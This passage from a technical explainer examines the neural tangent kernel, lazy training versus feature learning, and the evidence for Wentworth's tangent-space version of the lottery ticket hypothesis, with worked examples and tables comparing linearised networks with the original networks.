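Each training output gives one such equation, and each parameter is an unknown. For Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network, fitting ten target scores for every CIFAR-10 training image would require solving 500,000 equations in more than 1.5 million unknowns. If the equations are compatible, they have infinitely many solutions, but having more unknowns than equations doesn't guarantee that they are compatible. In the example above, the point (−1, 1) alone gives the equation 0 = 1, which has no solution even though there are two unknowns.

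A gradient step that corrects the output on one example also changes it on others. Take the squared loss ½(f − y)² and a step of size η on an example (x′, y′). The linearised output at any input x then changes by

−η · Θ(x, x′) · (f_lin(x′) − y′), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀)

The function Θ is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). It is large when the parameter changes that affect the output at x′ also affect the output at x. The kernel stays fixed throughout training in the linearised network, but in a real network it changes because the gradients change as the parameters move.

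In the example, Θ(x, x′) = xx′ + 1 if both inputs are positive, and zero otherwise. So Θ(1, 1) = 2, Θ(2, 1) = 3 and Θ(−1, 1) = 0. A step on the training point at x = 1 therefore changes the output at x = 2 by 1.5 times as much as the output at x = 1, and doesn't change the output at x = −1.

The kernel also determines how fast the linearised network learns. Let K be the table of kernel values for every pair of training points. For the two points at x = 1 and x = 2, its rows are (2, 3) and (3, 5). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the behaviour of the training errors r when the steps are very small:

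dr/dt = −K r

The eigenvectors of K are combinations of errors that shrink independently, each at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalues are about 6.85 and 0.146, so one combination of the two errors takes 47 times as long to shrink as the other. Adding the point (−1, 1) gives K a row of zeros and therefore a zero eigenvalue, and the corresponding combination of errors never shrinks. In general, as Zhao says, if K is singular (has a zero eigenvalue), the linearised network can't fit arbitrary labels on those training points.

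### Wentworth's proposal

Wentworth set out his proposal in an April 2021 blog post called *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. He began with a stronger hypothesis than the one Frankle and Carbin had tested, in which the random network contains a subnetwork that is already decent at the task, and training reinforces it and dampens the rest. Wentworth found this implausible in its strongest forms. He didn't think modern networks were big enough to contain, by luck, a neuron that reliably detects dogs. He also wasn't persuaded by subnetworks that detect dogs after pruning. Cutting connections changes what the remaining neurons compute, so he thought pruning itself did much of the optimisation.

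He proposed that the tickets are, roughly, the functions in the parameter tangent space at initialisation. The random draw of θ₀ determines this set of functions. Training then discards the functions that don't match the data and ends up with one that does.

A ticket is now identified by Δθ, which can change all the weights at once, rather than by a mask that selects a subnetwork. Applying a mask also changes the parameters, since setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, but removing nine weights in ten this way is usually far too large a change for the linear approximation to be accurate. The tangent space also changes the explanation for why a bigger network should do better. Lenet-300-100 has a finite, if enormous, number of masks, while its tangent space is a continuum with up to 266,200 dimensions. It makes little sense to count tickets in a continuum, but a larger network can have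 more independent directions in which to adjust its function.

Readers of the post discussed whether this brings back the idea that a dog-detecting neuron must exist from the start. Suppose training stays in the tangent space and the network learns to recognise dogs. The proposal then implies only that the initial function plus some weighted sum of the building blocks, taken from every layer of the network, recognises dogs, even if no single neuron or building block does.

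All of this depends on the linear approximation being accurate in practice. Wentworth took it to work quite well, because the parameters of a large network move so little during training that the resulting Δθ nearly solves the linearised equations. Very wide networks with suitably scaled weights can meet this condition throughout training. If the parameters move too far, training ends at a function outside the tangent space and is no longer selecting among the functions within it.

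Wentworth presented the idea with low confidence. He said at the start that he wouldn't bet against someone likely to understand the subject, and acknowledged leaving out some details, such as that different tickets don't carry exactly the same weight. But he expected the tangent-space picture to be a better mental model than the original for people who already found the original useful.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, suggested a simple test in the comments: initialise a random network, solve directly for the lowest-loss point in its tangent space, and check whether the result is about as good as that of ordinary training. For squared loss, finding that point means solving one large linear system, with some regularisation to choose among the solutions. For many other losses, it is a convex problem, which has efficient solution methods with guarantees.

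The test can require a lot of memory. For ten scores on each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, K has 250 billion entries, which take up about a terabyte at four bytes each. Researchers can avoid storing K by training the linearised network with SGD, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did. They found that the gap between a network and its linearised version depends heavily on the architecture, the size of the dataset and the task.

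If the linearised network clearly failed to match the real network's performance when trained in the same way, that would count against Wentworth's premise, because a network that stays close to its linear approximation should perform about as well as that approximation. Matching performance would be weaker evidence for the premise, because two models can reach the same accuracy with different functions, so the real network could still have left the tangent space.

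### The comparison with a Newton step

One reader asked whether, on this view, SGD's thousands of steps amount to a single update from the initial parameters. Wentworth replied that they sort of do, but that the update is a step of Newton's method, not a gradient step.

Newton's method solves an equation by replacing it with its linear approximation and solving that instead. To solve h(θ) = 0 with one unknown, it moves from θ₀ to θ₀ − h(θ₀)/h′(θ₀), the point where the tangent line crosses zero. For a network, h is the list of training errors, and setting its linear approximation to zero gives the training equations of the linearised network.

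The two-parameter example shows how this differs from a gradient step. At a = 1 and b = 0, both outputs are 0.5 too high. The Newton step, (Δa, Δb) = (0, 0.5), fits both points at once. The gradient of the summed squared loss is (1.5, −1), so the first gradient step lowers a and raises b in the ratio 3 to 2. But a was already correct, and later steps have to bring it back. With a learning rate of 0.25, gradient descent on the linearised network needs more than 130 steps to get both errors below 0.001. Raising the learning rate can't speed this up much, because the errors grow when it is above about 0.29.

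The tangent space contains the result of every possible Δθ, not just multiples of the initial gradient. This answers another reader's objection that the tangent space must favour common examples. The initial gradient does favour them. If there are a hundred training examples of one kind and one of another, the gradient over the whole dataset is mostly determined by the hundred, and moving along it far enough to fix the single example would badly overshoot on the others. But having a hundred copies of one equation doesn't change which Δθ solves the system, although it does change how quickly gradient descent reduces each error.

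The comparison with Newton's method applies to the end point of training. If training stops early, gradient descent will have fitted the combinations of errors that shrink quickly and left the slower ones partly unfitted, whereas a Newton step fits them all equally. Wentworth also warned that taking this step directly on a real network would cause numerical problems, because a system with more unknowns than equations has no unique solution.

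### Which solution gradient descent reaches

For squared loss, if gradient descent on the linearised network reaches an exact fit, that fit is the closest one to θ₀. The proof extends Zhang and colleagues' result for ordinary linear models, with the network's gradients in place of the inputs.

1. Every step adds multiples of the training gradients ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀) to the parameters. Training starts at Δθ = 0, so Δθ is always a weighted sum of these gradients.
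2. Suppose training converges to an exact fit Δθ*. Any other exact fit has the form Δθ* + z, where z leaves every training output unchanged. That means ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀) · z = 0 for every i.
3. Since Δθ* is a weighted sum of vectors that are all perpendicular to z, it is perpendicular to z itself. By Pythagoras, ‖Δθ* + z‖² = ‖Δθ*‖² + ‖z‖².

Every other exact fit is therefore further from θ₀. Zhao proves this for very small steps, but the argument works for steps of any size as long as training converges. It also works for SGD, because a step on a few examples still adds only multiples of training gradients.

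When K is invertible, we can write the solution down without training anything. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the training gradients, and let y − f₀ be the list of differences between the targets and the initial outputs. Running Lee and colleagues' formula for the parameters forward to infinite time gives

Δθ* = Jᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

and the prediction at a new input x is

f_lin(x) = f(x, θ₀) + Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

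where Θ(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and each training input. In the example, y − f₀ is (−0.5, −0.5), and K⁻¹ turns it into (−1, 0.5). At x = 0.25 the kernel values are 1.25 and 1.5, so the prediction is 0.25 − 1.25 + 0.75 = −0.25, as before.

With two points and two parameters, there was only one exact fit. If we keep only the point (1, 0.5), any Δa and Δb with Δb = Δa + 0.5 fit it, and gradient descent selects one of these solutions. The gradient at this point is (1, −1), so training can only change a and b by equal and opposite amounts, and it ends at Δa = −0.25 and Δb = 0.25. The prediction at x = 2 is then 1.25. The earlier solution, Δa = 0 and Δb = 0.5, also fits the point and predicts 1.5 at x = 2, but it is further from the start and gradient descent doesn't reach it.

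This conflicts with part of Wentworth's summary, which says that SGD effectively picks at random among the tickets that fit the data. Within the linearised model, with squared loss, the choice isn't random once θ₀ is fixed, and even the order of the training examples makes no difference to an exact fit. The randomness is in the draw of θ₀, which determines both the initial function and the building blocks. Had the example started at a = 2 and b = 0, training on the single point (1, 0.5) would have led to a prediction of 2.2 at x = 2. (Wentworth based his claim on experiments with real networks, so it needs separate evidence.)

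The result also suggests which regulariser to use in Kosoy's test. Zhao shows that penalising the squared length of the solution, and shrinking the penalty to zero, selects the same exact fit as gradient descent from the origin. Solving the linear system directly with a very small penalty on ‖Δθ‖² should therefore give nearly the same function as fully training the linearised network. A different regulariser might select a function, better or worse, that gradient descent would never reach.

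Other training methods can select other solutions. Adam and similar optimisers rescale the step for each parameter separately, so their updates need not be weighted sums of the training gradients. A change of variables can also lead to a different solution. Zhao gives the example of the equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. Gradient descent on x₁ and x₂ from zero reaches (0.2, 0.4), the solution closest to the origin. If we write each variable as the square of another and run gradient descent on the new variables from tiny equal starting values, it approaches (0, 0.5) instead. With the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, there is no exact fit at any finite distance from θ₀, so there is no nearest one.

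## When a network stays close to its linear approximation

A smooth network stays close to its linear approximation for the first few small steps of training, but the tangent-space reading holds only if it stays close until training ends. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this *lazy training*. It happens when the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters barely change. Its opposite is *feature learning*, in which training changes both how the hidden units respond to inputs and the gradients.

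### Many small changes

Take a network with one input x, a hidden layer of m units and one output:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼx)

Here φ is a smooth nonlinear function, and the weights aⱼ and wⱼ start as independent random numbers of typical size 1, with random signs. A sum of m such terms has a typical size of √m, so dividing by √m keeps the initial output around 1 for any width.

Suppose training has to change the output at x = 1 by about 1. The slope of the output with respect to wⱼ is aⱼφ′(wⱼ)/√m, or roughly 1/√m in size. If every wⱼ moves a distance δ in whichever direction helps, the m contributions of δ/√m add up to √m · δ. The total is 1 when δ = 1/√m, so each weight moves about 0.1 in a network with 100 hidden units and about 0.01 in one with 10,000.

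The slopes hardly change over such short distances. Moving wⱼ by δ changes φ′(wⱼ) by about δφ″(wⱼ), which is a fraction of about 1/√m. The linear approximation leaves out m terms like ½aⱼφ″(wⱼ)δ²/√m, which add up to at most 1/√m, up to a constant factor. So the error is roughly 10% of the output change with 100 units and 1% with 10,000. Moving the aⱼ as well adds errors of the same order. With ReLU units, the error comes from the units that switch on or off. About √m of them do, and each contributes at most about 1/m, so the total is again at most about 1/√m.

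### What the theorems assume

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved a general version for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. The weights start as independent standard normal numbers, and each layer divides its sums by the square root of the number of units feeding into it. The training set stays fixed while the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. Two things then happen:

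- At initialisation, the neural tangent kernel converges to a fixed function that depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters, but not on the particular random draw.
- During training with infinitely small steps, the kernel stays at that limit for any finite stretch of time over which the total push from the loss remains bounded. Squared loss meets this condition because the error only shrinks.

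The second result assumes that φ has a bounded second derivative. This excludes ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues say the assumption doesn't seem strictly necessary.

The first result implies that, in the infinite-width limit, no draw of the initial weights has much advantage over another. Every draw gives the same kernel, so draws differ only in the initial function and in the errors training has to correct.

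Lee and colleagues bounded the gap between the network and its linearised version. Their theorem assumes squared loss, hidden layers of equal width n, inputs of length at most 1 and a limiting kernel with no zero eigenvalue on the training data. The learning rate must also be below

η_critical = 2 / (λ_min + λ_max)

where λ_min and λ_max are the kernel's smallest and largest eigenvalues. Then, with probability close to one, the gap between the two outputs and the change in the kernel are at most of order 1/√n at every moment of training, however long it lasts. For the two training points in the earlier example, the formula gives about 0.286, just under the rate of 0.29 at which the errors start to grow.

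Whether a learning rate counts as small depends on how the network is parameterised. Most code starts with smaller weights instead of dividing by √n. This gives the same functions, but Lee and colleagues note that the equivalent learning rate is then smaller by a factor of the width. Someone who doubles the width of such a network and keeps the same learning rate is therefore not using the theorem's setup.

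The theorem also doesn't specify how wide a network must be for a given dataset. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the kernel fell with width at close to 1/n, faster than the theorem requires. But they found that the gap between a network and its linearised version grew with the size of the dataset, and that networks had to be wider to offset this. The variance of the initial weights also matters. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, cite a 2022 result by Seleznova and Kutyniok that the kernel stays constant for some variances and not for others.

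### Scale rather than width

Chizat and colleagues argue that lazy training has less to do with the number of parameters than with the scale of the output. Their argument compares how much a small training step lowers the loss with how much it changes the gradients. Let E be the size of the initial error, G the size of the output's gradient and C the size of its second derivative, or curvature. For squared loss:

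1. A step with learning rate η moves the parameters a distance of about ηGE.
2. The loss, ½E², falls by about η(GE)², which is a fraction 2ηG² of its value.
3. The gradient changes by at most ηGE · C, which is a fraction ηEC of its size.

Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the gradient changes much. Leaving out the factor of 2, this holds when

κ = E · C / G² ≪ 1

The condition requires the initial error times the curvature to be small compared with the squared size of the gradient. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a network with a large κ can still be lazy.

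In the network with m hidden units, E and G are both about 1. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that the curvature for the hidden weights is about 1/√m, apart from a slowly growing logarithm, because the slope for one unit's weight doesn't depend on the other units' weights. So κ is also about 1/√m, as the first calculation suggested.

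Multiplying the output by a constant α increases both G and C by a factor of α, so κ falls by a factor of α if E stays the same. This requires the initial output to be close to zero, because it is also multiplied by α. Chizat and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the initial output, or by pairing each hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite output weight.

Even a single hidden unit can be lazy. Take the earlier network a · ReLU(x − b), which starts at a = 1 and b = 0, and magnify only its departure from the initial function:

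f_α(x) = ReLU(x) + α[a · ReLU(x − b) − ReLU(x)]

With α = 1, this is the original network, whose bend moved from 0 to 0.5 to fit the points (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). With α = 100 and a learning rate reduced to match, the bend moves only to 0.005. The trained model then agrees with its linear approximation everywhere except between 0 and 0.005.

This laziness can prevent a network from learning some points. The original network could learn (−1, 1) alongside (1, 3) and (2, 4), because fitting the last two moved its bend past −1. With α = 100, a bend at −0.02 is enough to fit those two, so the unit is always inactive at x = −1 and the model never learns (−1, 1).

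Chizat and colleagues prove that, for smooth models whose initial output is zero, the parameters move a distance of order 1/α over a fixed training time, and the outputs of the model and its linear approximation differ by order 1/α. With squared loss, both results hold throughout training if the linearised model can fit any targets on the training data.

Large initial weights have a similar effect to a large α. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units on 15 points labelled by a network with three hidden units. When the initial weights were small, the hidden units turned towards the three directions that the labelling network used, but when the initial weights were large, they hardly moved. The training loss ended near zero in both cases, so we can't tell from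 a good fit to the training data whether training was lazy.

### Scalings that allow feature learning

Suppose we divide the output of the two-layer network by m instead of √m. Each slope is now about 1/m, and moving all m hidden weights by δ changes the output by only about δ. To change it by 1, every weight has to move about as far as its own starting size, at any width. This is called *mean-field* scaling, and the hidden units keep changing even in the limit of infinite width. (The learning rate has to grow with m to make up for the smaller slopes.)

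Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this to deeper networks. They classified a family of scalings by what happens at infinite width. Each scaling sets how the multipliers, initial weights and learning rate depend on width. Except for scalings in which training blows up or does nothing, each leads either to feature learning or to training with a fixed kernel. The standard scaling leads to a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu consider the lack of feature learning a fatal weakness of the NTK as a model of real networks.

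They proposed an alternative, the *maximal update parametrisation*, in which every layer learns features in the limit. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that it is maximal because larger multipliers would make the signals or their changes grow without bound as the width increases. So we can't infer that a network is nearly linear from its large size alone, without knowing how its builders scaled the weights and the learning rate with its width.

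### Large learning rates

A high learning rate can end laziness even with the √m scaling. To see how, remove the nonlinearity from the two-layer network, set x = 1 and train the output towards zero. The output is f = a · w/√m, where a and w are the lists of weights, and the kernel is the single number λ = (‖a‖² + ‖w‖²)/m, which starts near 2. One gradient step on the loss ½f² gives exactly

f_new = f · (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m)
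λ_new = λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4)

While f is much smaller than √m, the terms with f²/m are negligible, so the kernel stays constant and each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, as in the linearised network. The error shrinks if η is below 2/λ. If η is above 2/λ, the error grows. It would grow forever in the linearised network, but in the real network f eventually reaches the order of √m and the kernel starts to change according to the second equation. If ηλ is below 4, the kernel falls until η is below 2/λ, and the error begins to shrink.

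For example, let m = 10,000, λ = 2 and f = 1, and choose η = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1. The error switches sign and roughly doubles at each step, peaking at about 57 on the seventh step. By the eighth step the kernel has fallen to 0.26. Training then converges, with the kernel at about 0.15, less than a tenth of its initial value. At η = 0.5, the same network would have converged with its kernel almost unchanged.

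*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) calls this the *catapult effect* and reports it in realistic deep networks too. Training is in a lazy phase at learning rates below about 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the curvature at initialisation. At higher rates it enters a catapult phase, in which the full network converges but its linear approximation does not, and at still higher rates training diverges. The paper conjectures that the maximum learning rate for ReLU networks is about 12/λ₀ and confirms this in many cases. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the boundary between the lazy and catapult phases gets sharper with width, and the catapult takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the width, so it is quick even in huge networks. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds a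 similar effect with logistic loss in networks without nonlinearities, under conditions on how well the data separate into classes.

The infinite-width theorems also keep the dataset fixed, so the network is enormous compared with its data. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, let the width N, the number of examples and the input dimension grow together. They fix the output weights and take two gradient steps on the hidden weights, with learning rates proportional to N^α₁ and N^α₂, where both exponents are below ½. The second step adds α₂/(½ − α₁) directions, rounded down, to the hidden weights. With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45, it adds two. In this setting, a learning rate that grows fast enough with width leads to feature learning within two steps.

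### Depth

The theorems let the width go to infinity while the depth stays fixed. A short calculation shows why the order matters. In a network without nonlinearities, with n units per layer and suitably scaled normal weights, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. After L layers, the variance of the squared length, relative to its squared mean, is

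(1 + 2/n)ᴸ − 1

With 1,000 units per layer, this is about 0.02 after 10 layers and about 6.4 after 1,000 layers. The kernel is built from such lengths, so if depth grows in proportion to width, the kernel does not converge to the fixed limit that Jacot and colleagues found. A network's kernel could still stay close to its random initial value during training, but their theorems no longer guarantee it.

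Depth can also strengthen feature learning where the scaling already allows it. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) calculates how one gradient step changes the similarity between inputs at each layer of an infinitely wide network with mean-field scaling. The change in layer ℓ is proportional to η²ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, so at the same learning rate it is 385 times larger in the tenth layer than in the first. The derivation covers only networks without nonlinearities.

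### Losses that keep pushing

Most of these results are for squared loss. With cross-entropy loss, which has no exact fit at any finite distance from θ₀, the push on the outputs never stops. With two classes and an output z that is positive when the network favours the correct one, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps falling as z grows. If the kernel for a single training example stayed at 1, the output would follow

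dz/dt = 1/(1 + eᶻ)

Starting from zero, z would be about 4.6 at time 100 and 9.2 at time 10,000. It grows slowly but without limit. In the √m network, each weight has to move about z/√m, so a very wide network could stay lazy for a long training run, but no finite width would keep it lazy forever. Lee and colleagues saw a related problem in their cross-entropy experiments. If a network and its linearised version had drifted apart before the outputs entered this slow growth, the gap grew much larger late in training.

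Plenk and colleagues found two ways to keep training lazy. The first adds a penalty for leaving the initial parameters, so that training minimises

cross-entropy loss + ½β‖θ − θ₀‖²

The penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² starts at zero, and with very small steps the total loss never increases. The penalty therefore can't exceed the initial cross-entropy loss L₀, so the parameters stay within √(2L₀/β) of θ₀. This limit doesn't grow with width, while the curvature within it falls roughly as 1/√n. For smooth networks with the √n scaling, Plenk and colleagues prove that the gap to the linearised network is of order 1/√n throughout training, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ordinary weight decay doesn't give the same guarantee, because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of θ₀.

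The second is *label smoothing*, which gives every class a positive target probability. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the best output is ln 9, or about 2.2, so training doesn't push the output any higher. Plenk and colleagues prove the same kind of result for label smoothing without any penalty, at least for the differences between class scores, which alone determine the predicted probabilities.

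They tested label smoothing and the penalty on a four-layer network that learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing, it settled, but only after moving noticeably. With the penalty at β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even at fairly low widths. Changing the loss or the labels can therefore make a classifier lazy, but this doesn't show that classifiers trained in the usual way are lazy.

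### Why small weight changes are not enough

Wentworth's premise depends on the parameters barely moving. In the √m network, each weight moves only 1/√m, but there are m hidden weights, so the total distance is √(m × 1/m) = 1 at every width. The linear approximation improves with width because the curvature falls.

Making each parameter's movement smaller doesn't make the linear approximation more accurate if the curvature doesn't fall as the number of parameters grows. The function sin((θ₁ + … + θₘ)/√m) is an example. If every θ starts at zero and moves by 1/√m, the linear approximation predicts an output of 1, but the actual output is sin 1, or about 0.84. The error is the same whether m is a hundred or a billion.

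Similarly, a hidden layer in a real network can learn a new feature without any weight moving far. In a layer of 1,000 units, each unit might receive 1,000 inputs of size about 1 through random weights of size about 0.03. Because the signs are random, the weighted inputs partly cancel and add up to about 1. If training changes every weight by 0.001, or about 3%, always in the direction that raises the unit's response to one kind of input, the 1,000 changes together add 1 to that response, as much as the original signal.

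In the lazy regime, the weights between hidden layers move even less. Lee and colleagues measured a relative change proportional to 1/n, which would be around 0.1% in a layer of this width. Each weight might therefore move by about 0.1% in lazy training and 3% in feature learning, and both percentages shrink towards zero as the network gets wider. A better test of Wentworth's premise than the size of these movements is to measure how much the gradients or the kernel change during training, or to compare the trained network's outputs with those of its linearised version.

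## How well linearised networks perform against the originals

Wentworth's proposal assumes that a network's linear approximation performs almost as well as the network itself. Researchers have tested this in several ways that are easy to confuse. Some train the linearised version of a particular finite network and compare its accuracy with the original's. Others compute the kernel of an infinitely wide network with the same architecture and use it to make predictions. A stricter test is to train both a network and its linearised version and check whether their outputs agree throughout training.

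The accuracy of a finite network's linearised version is the most direct evidence about the tangent-space reading, because only that version is confined to the network's parameter tangent space. An infinite-width kernel describes an idealised network, which can be more or less accurate than the real one.

### The same network, linearised

In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) trained two older image networks, LeNet (about 60,000 parameters) and AlexNet (about 60 million), along with linearised versions of both. They also widened LeNet up to 60 times and AlexNet up to 4 times, the most their hardware's memory allowed. They used squared loss because any finite network trained long enough with cross-entropy leaves the lazy regime. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

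| Network and dataset | Width | Original | Linearised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | standard | 99.2 | 93.2 | 6.0 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 60 times | 99.4 | 98.9 | 0.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | standard | 62.5 | 42.3 | 20.2 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 60 times | 78.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet, ten ImageNet classes | standard | 53.8 | 35.2 | 18.6 |
| AlexNet, ten ImageNet classes | 4 times | 57.0 | 39.2 | 17.8 |

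The ten ImageNet classes are all kinds of snake, which makes them hard to tell apart. With only 500 test images and one run per result, the small change in AlexNet's gap with width means little, but the gap itself is much too large to be due to the choice of test images.

On MNIST, the linearised LeNet at standard width was about as accurate as logistic regression on the raw pixels, which gets about 92% right, so LeNet's gradients at initialisation were hardly more useful as features than the pixels themselves. At 60 times the width, the linearised network came within half a percentage point of the original. This is the best evidence in the table that linearised networks perform "almost as well", though the linearised network still made nearly twice as many errors (1.1% against 0.6%). On CIFAR-10, widening helped the linearised network more than the original but left a gap of 13 points between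 them. The widened linearised LeNet was only 3 points more accurate than the ordinary LeNet, despite having roughly 3,600 times as many parameters.

Some of the gap depends on the training settings. With the settings that suited the original AlexNet, the linearised version was about 25 points behind at standard width. Samarin and colleagues narrowed the gap to about 18 points by raising the linearised version's learning rate tenfold and weakening the penalty on large weights.

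Chizat and colleagues found even larger gaps in more modern networks on CIFAR-10. They widened VGG-11 by a factor of 8 and ResNet-18 by a factor of 7, and made training lazy by multiplying the output by 10 million. To confirm that it was lazy, they checked that the hidden units were active for the same test images before and after training. The widening factors here are from the original paper; Samarin and colleagues give 6 for VGG-11 and both 7 and 8 for ResNet-18.

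| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times wider, ordinary training | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| VGG-11, 8 times wider, linearised | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-18, 7 times wider, ordinary training | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-18, 7 times wider, linearised | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Linear methods can do much better than this on CIFAR-10 without learning any features. Chizat and colleagues cite one that reached 84.2% with random features and another that reached 82.3% with features from a fixed wavelet-based transform. So having fixed features doesn't fully explain the linearised networks' low accuracy. The gradients of a randomly initialised VGG-11 or ResNet-18 seem to be poor features for this task, or at least hard to train on.

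"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" also reports an experiment that isolates the effect of laziness. The experiment kept VGG-11 at its ordinary width and changed only the multiplier on the network's output, from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped as the multiplier grew, then levelled off. The architecture and data stayed the same, so the network's size can't explain the drop.

The same thing happened in a much simpler setting, where a network with 50 hidden units learned from 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, labelled by a network with three hidden units. Larger initial weights made training lazier and raised the test loss, until it matched that of the linearised model. The lazy networks still did worse when training was stopped at the best moment. When Chizat and colleagues widened the network, the test loss rose under the √m scaling but stayed fairly close to zero under the mean-field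 scaling.

### Why linearised networks fit the training data poorly

Many of these linearised networks did badly even on their training images. At standard width, Samarin and colleagues' linearised LeNet correctly labelled 92.9% of its training images on MNIST and 42.9% on CIFAR-10, and their linearised AlexNet correctly labelled 54.7% of its training images of snakes. A model with too much capacity would instead be expected to fit its training images well and fail on new ones.

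For LeNet, part of the explanation is that the network has too few parameters. On CIFAR-10, the matrix of training gradients J has 500,000 rows, one per equation, but only about 60,000 columns, one per parameter. Its rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed about 60,000, so the linearised network can't fit arbitrary targets. Doubling the width gives about 240,000 parameters, which is still too few.

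AlexNet has plenty of parameters: at least 60 million unknowns for 130,000 equations. Samarin and colleagues suspect that J nevertheless has a low rank in effect, because many of its rows are almost combinations of others. To measure this they used the *effective rank*, which depends on the singular values σᵢ of J. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the kernel table K. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and

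effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. If a few are much larger than the others, the effective rank is far below the ordinary rank. In the earlier example with two training points, the eigenvalues of K were about 6.85 and 0.146, so the singular values of J are about 2.62 and 0.38. J has rank 2, but its effective rank is about 1.46.

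Samarin and colleagues computed the effective rank for 600 images, which give J 6,000 rows. It was far below 6,000 at every width they tried, for both LeNet on MNIST and AlexNet on the snakes. Wider networks had higher effective ranks, and their linearised versions also fitted the training data better.

A low effective rank doesn't rule out an exact fit, but it can make gradient descent extremely slow to reach one, because errors with small eigenvalues shrink slowly. Chizat and colleagues measured the eigenvalues for VGG-11 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, which give 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest (0.2%) were about ten times larger than the rest, which fell off roughly in proportion to 1/i, where i is the position in the ranking. On this pattern, the last eigenvalue is about 4,500 times smaller than the first. With a learning rate of 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, halving the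 error associated with the last one takes about 3,000 steps, each over the whole dataset.

Using all 50,000 images can only worsen this ratio, because adding examples to K never raises its smallest eigenvalue or lowers its largest. Chizat and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced the photographs with random pixels, which suggests that it comes from the architecture rather than the images.

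Part of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from slow training, even where the tangent space contains a better function. Kosoy's test would help because it solves directly for the best point in the tangent space. But it wouldn't necessarily favour the linearised network, because an exact fit also fits the combinations of errors that training reduces slowly, and these may be mostly noise.

### Infinitely wide networks

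With an infinite-width kernel, the fully trained network's prediction can be computed directly, without gradient descent. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) gives an efficient way to compute the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional ReLU network, even when the network uses pooling, which combines signals from different parts of the image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 77% with the kernel of an 11-layer network that averages each feature over the whole image before the output, 10 percentage points higher than the best earlier result for a comparable method with a fixed kernel.

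Finite networks of the same design were still more accurate. For 21 layers, Samarin and colleagues quote accuracies of 83.3% for the finite network and 77.1% for the infinite-width kernel with this averaging, and 75.6% and 64.1% without it. Slow training can't explain these gaps, because the kernel predictions don't depend on training time. The averaging adds 13 points to the kernel's accuracy, so a kernel's performance depends heavily on the architecture it comes from.

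The 77% is also well above the accuracy of the linearised VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to an architecture designed to avoid the badly spread eigenvalues. The 77% is not an estimate of the accuracy an ordinary finite network would have if linearised.

Lee and colleagues note that, for a given architecture, the kernel of a network of width n starts at a distance of order 1/√n from the infinite-width kernel, but training then moves it by only about 1/n in their wide networks. The network's initial kernel should therefore predict its training better than the infinite-width kernel does, and in their experiments it did. The initial kernel can still give lower test accuracy, because its random differences from the infinite-width kernel can make it worse at predicting the labels.

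Whether infinite width helps or hurts depends on the kind of network. Lee and colleagues cite earlier results by Novak and others in which infinitely wide networks did as well as finite ones, or better, for many fully connected architectures. For convolutional networks without pooling, the finite ones did better. (These results are for a related kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer.)

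In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested the equivalence between wide networks and kernels on simulated data designed to suit the kernel. They drew 1,000 data points with 15 inputs each, and generated the target values from a tangent kernel for one hidden layer, so that this kernel would be the ideal predictor. They then trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 10,000 units on two thirds of the points, and repeated this 50 times. These are the average errors on the remaining points:

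| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel used to generate the data, and its two-layer version | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Kernel of an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

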